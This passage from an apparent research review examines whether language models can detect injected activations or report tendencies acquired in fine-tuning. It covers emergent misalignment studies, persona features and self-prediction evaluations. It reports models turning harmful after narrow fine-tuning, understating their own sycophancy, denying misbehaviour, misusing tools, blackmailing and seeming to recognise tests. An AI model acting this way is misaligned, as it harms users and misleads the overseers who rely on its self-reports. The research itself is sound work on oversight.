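Hahami and colleagues injected a pattern into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one, instead of asking a yes-or-no question. After fine-tuning on this task, Llama-1B's accuracy, averaged over layers and strengths, rose from 9.6 to 60.6 per cent, where guessing would give 10. The 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions gained less, reaching 34.7 and 28.3 per cent. They also report that the skill generalised to a task the models had not been trained on, judging which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. Llama-1B's average accuracy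 on that task rose from 30.2 to 52.2 per cent, which is only about chance, since guessing would give 50.

In all this training, researchers could mark each answer right or wrong because they knew what they had injected. They cannot do this for drift that nobody has noticed, because they do not know the correct answer.

### Injecting a tone or an emotion

No published experiment appears to have injected warmth, candour or flattery and then asked the model whether its manner had changed. In one example, Lindsey injected the difference between text in capital letters and ordinary text, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. Macar and colleagues found that one of the directions that triggered detection in Gemma separated casual from formal language. Both patterns are related to tone, but the researchers asked the models about an injected thought. A model could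 answer that question correctly without knowing whether its replies had become louder or more casual.

Researchers have also injected personality traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 traits and classifies how models respond as the strength of the injection increases. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), the experimenters injected a pattern for extraversion and asked the model to choose the five statements out of ten that best fitted its persona. The injection shifted its choices, so the model's self-description responded to the change, but the experimenters didn't ask it to compare its current persona with an earlier one. When the prompt also described a character, the model's choices followed the description and the injection had no visible effect.

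The closest experiment to a test of presence used emotions. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) injected patterns for pain, sadness and fear, among others, into open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The pain pattern clearly affected how Llama-3.1-8B came across. When the model completed prompts ending in "I feel:", words such as "guilty" or "worthless" appeared in 9 of 10 completions with a moderate-strength injection and in none without it.

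Ferrara then injected the patterns while models did neutral tasks, and afterwards asked them what, if anything, had changed. The possible answers were pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotion, or nothing. The models with 7 and 8 billion weights never named the injected pain in 35 of 36 combinations of model, wording and strength. In the remaining combination, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials. Llama also named pain in 3 of those 120 trials when the injection had been removed but it could read its altered answers, so even these few reports may have come from the text.

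Keeping the injection on during the question made little difference at the moderate strength, where no model named pain in more than 1.9 per cent of trials. At a higher strength, the Qwen models named it in at most 3.9 per cent. When uninjected copies of the same models read the altered answers as someone else's writing, they recognised pain in 15 to 79 per cent of them, depending on the model. In this case, a reader of the text could notice the change better than the model that had undergone it. Llama named pain in 37.8 per cent of its reports at the higher strength, but it also found pain in 38.3 per cent of neutral passages by someone else, so the injection was probably biasing all its judgements.

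The information was still present inside the models. Ferrara trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations, and it separated pain from sadness with at least 98 per cent accuracy just before the model answered. The models did better with some other emotions. At the higher strength, Qwen2.5-7B reported fear in itself in 37.2 per cent of trials, compared with 7.5 per cent when it judged a neutral passage.

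Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found a similar gap for other kinds of alteration. Eight open models with up to 15 billion weights could not tell altered runs from unaltered ones, although probes on two of the models did so with 75 and 95.8 per cent accuracy. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer but stated lower confidence after an alteration, so some information reached its output. These models are much smaller than Claude Opus 4.1 or Qwen3-235B, so the results don't contradict the successes with larger models. They are harder to reconcile with Hahami and colleagues' finding that even untrained models with a few billion weights could often tell which sentence contained an injection. The difference may be partly because Hahami and colleagues reported the best layer and strength for each model, and asked where the injection was instead of whether there had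 been one.

### A disturbance and a changed norm

An injection suddenly disrupts the model's normal processing. In Lindsey's main experiment, and in Lederman and Mahowald's, it began just before the question, after the model had processed the instructions normally. Macar and colleagues describe detection as recognising whether the model's internal state is consistent with the rest of the context. A fine-tuned model processes the entire context with its changed weights, so it has no undisturbed stretch to compare with.

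Suppose a model's activity along a "praise" pattern normally stays near 2 when it reads a business plan. An injection that raises it to 5 would stand out. If fine-tuning makes the model more flattering, the activity might be 5 for every business plan. A detector that had adjusted with the rest of the model would treat 5 as normal. But if the fine-tuning was light and left the detector unchanged, the detector might still respond.

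One way to test this, which nobody appears to have tried, is to measure the average difference in activations between the old and new versions and inject it into the old one. If the old version reported the injection but the new version, running normally, reported nothing, that would suggest that what counts as normal for the model had changed.

Some existing results offer indirect evidence on this question. Removing Gemma's refusal pattern was a lasting change to the model, yet the altered model reported an injected thought in only 7.3 per cent of control trials, and some of those reports may reflect a greater tendency to say yes. The version with a fixed vector added on every run never falsely reported an injected thought, but it was trained specifically to answer no when there was no other injection.

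A fine-tuned Qwen model in Ferrara's pain experiments behaved in the opposite way. Other researchers had trained a small set of added weights to stop it from denying that it has feelings. Under one wording of the question, the model with these weights reported "a pattern with no emotional character" in at least 90 per cent of trials, whether or not Ferrara had injected anything, and it never did so without them. The report depended on the fine-tuning but didn't describe what the fine-tuning had changed.

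In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) provide the clearest evidence that success with injections may not carry over to ordinary drift. They had eight models, with 1 to 27 billion weights, hold 100 ten-turn conversations each. They asked the models to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused and impulsive they were, and used probes to measure the same states in the activations. When they injected the patterns for these states, the ratings moved in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state.

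Over the course of the conversations, however, the probes' measures of happiness, interest and focus fell on average, while the models' own ratings of them rose. Injecting the probes' patterns changed the replies in ways that another model could recognise, which suggests that the probes were measuring the right thing. The mismatch seems to come partly from asking the models anything at all. A rating question shifted the probed state by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did a question about the length of the last reply. The ratings followed the state after the question much more closely than the state before it, which Martorell and Bianchi wanted to know about.

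## Whether models can report tendencies acquired in training

Fine-tuning also affects a model's answers about itself, so a model that became reckless through fine-tuning might describe itself as reckless even if its context contains no reckless replies.

### Training a tendency without naming it

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples that showed a tendency without describing it. In one experiment, the examples contained risky economic decisions but no statement that the model preferred risk. They then asked the models to describe themselves, with no examples in the context. They call a correct description under these conditions behavioural self-awareness.

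*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* quotes a typical exchange in which a model describes its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries as "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites another case, in which a model trained on code with security flaws stated, "The code I write is insecure."

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments on open models. After training on risky decisions, Gemma-2-9B described its tendency correctly in 100 per cent of its answers. Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, after training on insecure code, did so in 82 to 85 per cent, depending on how many weights the training could change. In a third task, a model learned to steer users into saying a secret word without saying it first. Its answers revealed the word in 56 to 72 per cent of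 cases.

Bozoukov and colleagues also produced these self-descriptions without changing any weights, by adding one fixed pattern to the activations at a single layer, as in concept injection. With the best pattern for each task, the models answered correctly 100 per cent of the time about risk and 87 per cent of the time about code. The patterns transferred poorly between tasks, with risk patterns producing correct answers about code at most 22 per cent of the time and code patterns producing correct answers about risk at most 11 per cent. The training had therefore not given the models a general ability to describe themselves.

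*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites an earlier result of this kind as evidence that models know their tendencies partly through introspection. But a pattern that pushes a model towards risky choices may also push it towards the word "risky", just as an injected bread pattern makes it more likely to write "bread". The answer would then be correct because it shares a cause with the tendency, even though the model had not examined that tendency.

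### When narrow training has broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has little to do with the training examples. After OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car-maintenance advice, the model's ideas for making money included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where narrow training on bad answers makes a model harmful in unrelated areas. It is a useful test of self-report because the training examples do not show or name the broader tendency.

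In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) asked whether models report changes in their behavior after fine-tuning. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025. They fine-tuned one copy of each on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and another on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then tried to reverse the effect by fine-tuning each copy again, on correct answers to the same questions or secure solutions to coding tasks. This gave them 15 models: three originals, six harmful models and six retrained ones.

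To measure harmfulness, they gave each variant 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice. They collected ten answers to each prompt, kept the one GPT-4.1 judged most harmful, and converted the scores to a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (severely harmful).

The self-ratings covered six pairs of opposites. Five pairs set being aligned, good, harmless, helpful or honest against its contrary, and the sixth concerned whether people should trust the model or fear it. The researchers asked about each pair in four formats:

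- **Choice.** The model picked one of two words, such as "harmless" or "harmful".
- **Number.** It placed itself on a scale from 0 to 10.
- **Agreement.** It rated from 1 to 5 how well a statement such as "I am honest rather than dishonest" described it.
- **Language.** The prompt stated, for example, that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful agents in German, and the researchers recorded which language the model used.

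They collected 500 responses for each combination of trait pair and format, then averaged the four formats. The format affected the results, with the trivia models rating themselves worst in the choice format and least badly in the number format.

On average, the self-rating rose from 0.04 in the original models to 0.53 in the harmful ones, then fell to 0.19 after retraining. Measured harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.55 and fell to 0.34. In a separate test, the models were asked what they would do in hypothetical situations, such as when telling the truth conflicted with their objectives. The original models chose the harmful option 2 per cent of the time, the harmful trivia models 90 per cent and the harmful code models 23 per cent.

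Across the 15 variants, harmfulness and self-rating had a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean the two measures ranked the variants identically. The correlation was 0.90 between harmfulness and stated intentions, and 0.89 between stated intentions and self-rating.

The average of 0.53 should be interpreted cautiously because a model answering at random would score about 0.5. The code models averaged 0.38 and often produced random or irrelevant output, so confusion may explain part of their increase, but it cannot explain the trivia models' 0.67 or their 90 per cent on intentions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that when models answered questionnaires in character, those fine-tuned on harmful data chose extreme ratings more often and answered less consistently. A change in self-rating can therefore partly reflect a change in how the model uses the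 scale.

### A recovery that had not fully happened

The averages hide large differences between the models. The table shows Vaugrante and colleagues' results for each model after harmful training and after retraining. The original models all scored 0.07 or 0.08 for harmfulness and 0.09 or less for self-rating.

| Model and training data | Harmfulness, harmful model | Harmfulness, retrained | Self-rating, harmful model | Self-rating, retrained |
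|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, trivia | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, trivia | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, trivia | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1, code | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, code | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, code | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

The full-size GPT-4.1 mostly recovered, and its self-ratings fell accordingly. The nano trivia model recovered only slightly, with its harmfulness falling from 0.73 to 0.60, but its self-rating dropped from 0.65 to 0.14, close to the original nano's 0.09. A developer who relied on the self-rating would have concluded that the retraining had worked. The mini trivia model had a similar but smaller gap.

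The mini code model erred in the other direction. It was more harmful than the full-size code model but rated itself much less harshly. When retraining cut its harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.32, its self-rating did not change.

The correlation of 0.79 is compatible with these failures because it includes the large contrast between the original models and the harmful ones. Among the six retrained variants alone, the published averages give a rank correlation of about 0.4. Six points are too few to establish a correlation, but this is the group a developer would look at when checking whether a repair has worked.

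Some of the gap may come from how the study measured harm. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer half the time, and retraining reduces this to one time in ten. The chance that at least one of ten answers is harmful falls only from 99.9 to 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The worst of ten answers can remain bad even when the typical answer has improved a lot. A question such as "Do you consider yourself harmless or harmful?" may be more about the typical answer. Still, few developers would want to release a model that gave one harmful answer in ten, even if it described itself as harmless.

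### Access to the tendency, or a new character

Vaugrante and colleagues mention two possible explanations for the change in self-ratings. The model may have some access to its own disposition, so that becoming more harmful causes it to rate itself as more harmful. Or the fine-tuning may have given the model a new persona that describes itself as harmful.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, describe the persona explanation using a theory from researchers at Anthropic, in which a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters while learning to predict text, and later training selects one of them, the helpful assistant. Training the assistant to give bad advice is evidence that it is a malicious character, so the model becomes more likely to act like one elsewhere. When asked whether it is harmful, it answers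 as a malicious character would, without needing any information about its own behaviour.

There is good evidence that fine-tuning can change a model's persona in this way. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature in a model's activations. Strengthening this feature makes the model more misaligned, and weakening it makes the model less so. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning of four open models strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to being an assistant. They searched a million web documents for the source of the features that caused the harm and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

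Some of the answers that Vaugrante and colleagues collected also sound like a stock villain's. When they asked models trained on wrong trivia answers what goal they would pursue if no one controlled them, the replies included "World Domination". Wrong trivia answers wouldn't teach a model that it had this goal, but a model could easily have picked up the idea from fiction.

Other results, however, are hard to reconcile with the persona explanation. Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data and asked each resulting model whether it resembled a description of an aligned AI system or one of a misaligned system. The models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports chose the misaligned description in 96 to 100 per cent of trials. The models trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice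 chose the aligned description every time. Yet when the researchers sampled ten answers to each prompt from these last three models, at least one answer was harmful for 65, 97 and 92 per cent of the prompts, respectively.

A second test divided the models in the same way. The researchers showed each model one of its own answers beside an invented answer of the opposite kind, and asked which it was more likely to give. When its own answer was very harmful, the financial model picked it 99 per cent of the time, but the insecure-code model did so only 14 per cent of the time. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97 per cent of the time when it was harmless. Llama 3.1 70B showed a weaker version of the same split between the two groups.

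The legal and security models did not call themselves misaligned, as they should have if a single malicious character produced both their behaviour and their self-descriptions. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some training data may strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without strengthening those behind self-description. In support, they report that the direction in the activations that separates harmful answers from harmless ones is nearly unrelated to the direction that separates bad self-ratings from good ones. They call this analysis preliminary, and it is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they calculated the two directions from very different tasks, and directions in a space with so many dimensions are usually close to unrelated unless something links them.

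These results don't support the access explanation either, since a model with reliable access to its harmful tendency should not reject its own harmful answers. They are consistent with the earlier finding that a model can report that it writes insecure code, because a model may describe a narrow habit correctly but its general character wrongly.

Weckauff and colleagues also changed the self-rating while leaving the behaviour almost unchanged. Before the harmful training, they fine-tuned some models on 600 examples in which the assistant claimed to be conscious. After the harmful training, these models gave about as many harmful answers as models trained without those examples, but rated themselves as more misaligned. At least part of the self-rating therefore depends on how the model has learned to talk about itself.

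The best evidence for access comes from a 2025 study by Plunkett and colleagues, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for how much each attribute of an option should count. The models could then report these weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. The persona explanation does not easily account for this, because no familiar character comes with a random set of numerical preferences.

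### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A developer could apply the same idea to a model's manner by training some copies to behave differently from how their manner would normally suggest. Suppose the developer fine-tunes four copies of a model on reviews of business plans. Two copies learn to praise 20 per cent of weak plans and two learn to praise 80 per cent. Within each pair, one copy writes kindly and the other curtly. The developer then asks each copy, in a new conversation, how many of 100 weak plans it would praise.

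If the copies have access to their tendencies, their answers should follow the trained rates, so the curt copy with an 80 per cent praise rate should report a high number. If they answer in character, the kind copies should report more praise than the curt ones, whatever their actual rates. Both could affect the answers, and the design would show how much each contributes. The developer would still need to check that another model could not give the same answers, a control that researchers have begun to use.

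In a further test, researchers could take a harmful model, suppress the persona features that Vetter and colleagues studied, and train the model until it was as harmful as before without letting those features return. If the self-rating stayed low, the earlier report had probably depended on the persona. This test would be harder to carry out because the new training might recreate the persona through other features.

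### Reporting a trait and reporting a change

Even a perfect self-rating would describe only the model's present tendency. In the study by Vaugrante and colleagues, the original, harmful and retrained models each answered the same questions separately, and the researchers, rather than the models, compared the answers. The retrained nano model rated itself at 0.14, but its answers did not indicate that an earlier version had rated itself at 0.65.

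Bozoukov and colleagues came closer to asking about a change. In one question, they told the model that they had fine-tuned it to choose between lotteries in a particular way, and asked which way. But this question includes the fact that a change has happened, which is what a developer looking for drift would want to learn from the model.

A developer can still look for change by asking the old and new versions of a model the same questions about their current tendencies, but the comparison is only as accurate as the two versions' reports. Accurate reports require models to know their general tendencies, and training them to predict individual answers may not help. *Strangers to Themselves* reports that in four model families, such training improved models' predictions of their answers to single prompts but not their knowledge of their broader tendencies. *Introspection Adapters* (2026),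 which presents a way to train models to describe what they have learned, says that models' self-awareness is unreliable without such training.

### Warmth and sycophancy

Most of this work studies tendencies that are either easy to name, such as taking risks, or extreme, such as encouraging violence. A developer worried about how a model comes across would usually be looking for milder changes, such as the model becoming warmer or more sycophantic (agreeing with or flattering users too much).

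*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes five models, including GPT-4o, that became less reliable and more sycophantic after researchers fine-tuned them to write more warmly. When users expressed sadness, for example, the warmer models affirmed users' false beliefs more often than the originals did. The researchers measured these changes in the models' outputs, so the results don't show whether the models could have reported them.

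Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared self-reports with behaviour for milder traits. They gave 12 models standard personality questionnaires, then tested them on tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. In the sycophancy task, a model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it switched sides. Only about 24 per cent of the links between a reported trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent went in the direction that studies of people predict, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The largest Qwen model did better, at 82 per cent, so the problem may be less severe in larger models. The human pattern is also a debatable standard, since a model's self-reports could predict its behaviour differently from how people's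 do.

When Han and colleagues instructed models to be agreeable, the models' self-rated agreeableness rose sharply, but their sycophancy did not measurably change. The models were prompted, not fine-tuned, so they could read the reason to call themselves agreeable. Still, a developer who took the higher self-rating as a sign of more sycophancy would have been wrong.

The persona explanation suggests that fine-tuning for warmth could cause the opposite error. Fictional villains often admit to being villains, so a model that has taken on a villain's character may describe its harmfulness fairly well. A warm character would call itself warm, but it would probably also call itself honest, and would be unlikely to mention that it agrees with people's false beliefs when they are sad. If so, a model that had become both warmer and more sycophantic would report only the increase in warmth.

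## Whether a model's self-description is about that model

A chatbot can describe itself correctly without knowing anything specific to itself. Suppose a chatbot says that it praises about half of all weak business plans, and a count of its replies confirms this. If most chatbots praise about half, and most say so when asked, it may only be making a good guess about chatbots in general. Its answer would probably stay the same if an update made it more flattering.

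The more hopeful view is that models have privileged access to information about themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, calls this the privileged access hypothesis. Researchers test it by checking whether a model describes its own behaviour better than another model can.

### Training models to predict themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, made the main experimental case for privileged access. They asked models about answers the models had not yet given. In one question, the model had to name the second character of the response it would give if a prompt listed Laos, Peru and Fiji and asked for the next country. If the model answers "Togo" when given that prompt, the correct prediction is "o". Asking for the whole response would have been too easy, because the model could ignore the framing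 and continue the list. Other questions asked whether the model would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options, or whether its next number would be even. The models had to predict without writing out any reasoning.

Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. The team then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on sets of prompts it had not trained on. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 26.4 to 48.5 per cent.

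Any model might learn that much from 30,000 examples, so each model was also trained on a record of another model's behaviour. GPT-4o, the more capable of the two, predicted Llama's behaviour with 31.8 per cent accuracy, compared with Llama's own 48.5. Llama predicted GPT-4o's behaviour with 36.6 per cent accuracy, compared with GPT-4o's own 49.4. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the gap. More data didn't close the gap either, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. The weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

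In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed how it responded to other prompts. This training included no questions about hypothetical behaviour. On prompts where the model's answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. Its predictions partly reflected the change, but it did not report that anything had changed.

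Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, internally working out the answer they would give and then reporting the relevant property of that answer. That would explain why the predictions followed the new behaviour, since the simulation would also use the altered weights. It would also explain why the models could not beat the most-common-answer baseline when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a response. A model can't work out a whole story before it produces the first word of its prediction.

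Sycophancy was another exception, and it matters more for presence. The team trained models to predict whether Llama would switch its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this with 74.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, but it had no advantage over GPT-4o, which reached 76.5 per cent after training on records of Llama's behaviour.

### Access or resemblance

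Llama may also predict Llama's behavior better than GPT-4o does simply because GPT-4o is less similar to Llama. People can often guess what a sibling will order in a restaurant without access to the sibling's mind. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that Binder and colleagues did not control for this similarity.

The researchers tested 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion weights. Some were near-twins that differed only in the random numbers their training started from. In one experiment, the researchers took pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and calculated which sentence each model gave the higher probability. They then asked the model which sentence was better English. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match a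 near-twin's.

The answers showed no such pattern. Even within a single model, the correlation between stated preferences and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. Once Song and colleagues accounted for the similarity between models, a model's answers had no special connection to its own probabilities. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result. This doesn't directly refute Binder and colleagues, because their models needed fine-tuning to show the effect and Song and colleagues didn't fine-tune theirs.

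In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models. He attributes this to each model's access to its own learned abstractions, and thinks the results don't show that models are explicitly aware of their own processing.

The difference between access and resemblance matters for drift. A new version of a model usually resembles the old one closely. If resemblance explains the advantage in self-prediction, the old version could predict the new version's behaviour almost as well as the new version could. The new version's self-description would then be least informative about the small differences a developer wants to find.

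*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter definition of introspection, under which a process counts only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. In the paper's example, someone takes a sleeper's temperature, and the sleeper wakes, reads the thermometer and announces a fever. The report is correct and the fever caused it, but it doesn't count as introspection because anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer too.

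Their experiment also concerned temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own setting was high or low. When asked to write a "crazy" sentence, they nearly always said high, whatever the real setting, and after a factual sentence, low. In a second study, the models were no better at judging their own setting than another model's, and no better than chance at either. They apparently based their answers on the style of the sentence, which any outsider could also do.

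### Nine behaviours and a matched question

Binder and colleagues mostly asked about single answers, but a change in presence is usually a change in disposition. *Strangers to Themselves*, by Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar, tests whether models can predict their own dispositions. Seven of its nine evaluations cover demographic bias, sycophancy, factual knowledge, choosing a wrong answer because it scores more points, misusing forbidden tools under pressure, lying under pressure, and extreme acts such as blackmail. In the other two, the model works as an airline's customer service agent, and the researchers record how often it breaks company policy and how often it passes the customer to a human.

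Six of the 12 entries are small and medium-sized models. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested once with reasoning off and once with low reasoning effort.

In the sycophancy test, for example, a model answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test that covers 57 subjects, and a simulated user then insists that a different option is correct. For each subject, the researchers measure how often the model abandons a correct answer. They also describe the situation to the model and ask in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer. In a matched question, they ask the same about a capable AI assistant in general.

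Blandfort and Pawar score the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates across subjects. If a model gives way in 10 per cent of chemistry cases, 40 per cent of law cases and 70 per cent of ethics cases, predictions of 1, 4 and 7 per cent would get a perfect score of 1 despite being far too low, because they rise in proportion to the measured rates. A model that predicts the same number for every subject scores 0 because it hasn't distinguished between them.

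Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give way in any subject. The researchers then showed it the actual questions with the user's objections and asked it to predict its own response to each. Its score rose to 0.20. The average measured behaviour of the other models scored 0.37, so it was a better guide to which subjects made Llama give way than Llama's own predictions.

Averaged over all models and evaluations, the results were similar:

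| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's own measured rates in other situations | 0.19 |
| The same record, read by Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.28 |
| Exact test items, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| Exact test items, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
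| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking a model about itself did not. With the exact items, the difference between the self question and the general question was −0.03, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.10 to 0.03. In a separate analysis, the six smaller models predicted about equally well from records of their own past behaviour and from one another's records.

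The 0.35 for other models' answers is high partly because it averages several models' predictions, which removes some of the random error in each. A fairer comparison scores each model's predictions against its own behaviour and then against every other model's. The predictions correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

This comparison also addresses an objection to the general question. A model asked about "AI agents in general" might describe itself instead, in which case the two questions would score alike even if the model could describe itself accurately. If that were happening, its answers should fit its own behaviour much better than other models' behaviour, but they fit it only slightly better.

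### How much there was to know

A model can't show self-knowledge about a behaviour that all models share. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate how much of each model's reliable variation is specific to it. Their formula is 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow. If r were 0.6 and c were 0.9, about 56 per cent of the variation would be specific to the model. The estimate was only about 4 per cent for factual knowledge, so a failure to show self-knowledge there means little. It was about 97 per cent for breaking airline policy, and sycophancy fell in between.

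Sycophancy also provides some evidence that the models' self-descriptions are about themselves. After the researchers controlled for other models' behaviour, the models' item-by-item predictions still correlated with their own sycophancy at 0.21 (interval 0.06 to 0.35). The researchers had not planned this test in advance. The remaining correlation might also come from a good reading of the questions that the other models happened not to share, so it does not prove self-knowledge.

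The frontier models' self-reports were not clearly better than the smaller models'. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, they scored 0.02 higher, but the interval ran from −0.12 to 0.17, which doesn't rule out a useful improvement. Across all 12 entries, models with more factual knowledge tended to give better self-reports, but with so few entries, the correlation of 0.48 could be due to chance. The study tested only three frontier models, at low reasoning effort, so it can't settle whether self-knowledge grows with scale.

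Other limits affect the results in different directions. All nine evaluations are public, and models' familiarity with them should make prediction easier, which strengthens the negative result. But some frontier models never misbehaved in some of the agent tests, possibly because they recognised that they were being tested, and this left no variation to predict. Several evaluations also had few situations to compare, with only seven in each of the airline tests. The researchers wrote down 13 expected outcomes before scoring the final test data. Nine held, one held partly and three failed. One of the three was that self-knowledge would be concentrated in two of the evaluations, as earlier results had suggested.

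None of the evaluations measured warmth or tone, or compared a model with an altered version of itself. The self-ratings that tracked induced harmfulness suggest that a large enough change can affect how a model describes itself, even if its ordinary self-reports are mostly generic.

### A flattering bias

Asking models about themselves changed their predictions but didn't make them more accurate. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models gave themselves a rate 15 percentage points lower, on average, than the one they gave AI agents in general. When they could see the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On the knowledge test, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves 7 points higher than the general agent, so they weren't just giving lower numbers whenever the question was about them.

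For sycophancy, models understated their own rate by 8 points and overstated the general agent's by 5. Over all nine evaluations, the general question had a smaller average bias than the self question (−7 points against −19), but its predictions missed by slightly more when overestimates and underestimates couldn't cancel out (27 points against 25), so it isn't simply a corrected version of the self question. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it has less weight than the outcomes they specified in advance.

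The wording may affect the kind of answer a model gives. Models tend to answer "Would you?" with a policy ("I would not") and a question about AI agents with an estimate. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72 per cent of their answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49 per cent when only the subject of the question changed. Describing the test more fully could strengthen the denial. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at first predicted that it would choose the high-scoring wrong answer 75 per cent of the time. Its average prediction fell to zero after the prompt explained that the test counted how often it picked wrong answers for points.

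Comparing self-reports from two versions of a model cancels out the bias only if both versions understate their sycophancy by the same amount. If both report that they never give way, the comparison won't show any change in their behavior. An update could also teach the model to deny sycophancy more firmly without making it less sycophantic, and the lower self-report would then look like an improvement.

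### Evidence on the other side

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations of its own behaviour were more useful to an outside model predicting that behaviour than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from access to the model's own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, showed it too. However, the other explanations came from different model families, so the advantage could still be due to how closely the explaining model resembles the one being explained. Explanations from a nearly identical model would have been a stricter comparison.

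Models can also learn to predict what influences their behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a function in a piece of code in 26 of 30 replies. After the researchers renamed two misleading parameters, it did so in 1 of 30. They then trained models to predict which edits would change the models' own responses, and the predictions improved even on prompts from a source not used in training. Karvonen and colleagues explicitly do not claim that making these predictions requires privileged access.

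*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes the results on privileged access as mixed. The results differ partly because models were asked for different things. Binder and colleagues found an advantage for short answers to single prompts but none for sycophancy, and Blandfort and Pawar found almost none for rates over many situations.

### Where a tendency would be stored

Blandfort and Pawar offer an explanation for this difference, which they label as interpretation. When a model processes a prompt that ends "Near the summits of Mount", its activations already contain information about the next word, and training can teach the model to report that information. But a rate over many situations exists only as a result of how the weights respond to one situation after another. If a model praises 60 of 100 weak plans, each run computes a response to one plan, and no run needs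 to compute the number 60.

On this view, fine-tuning can teach a model to state a rate only as a separate fact, like a capital city. The model would know the rate for the situations covered in training but could not work out others. The researchers found this pattern when they repeated the training of Binder and colleagues on other models. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on single prompts rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, while the correlation between its self-reported rates and its behaviour went from 0.18 to 0.19.

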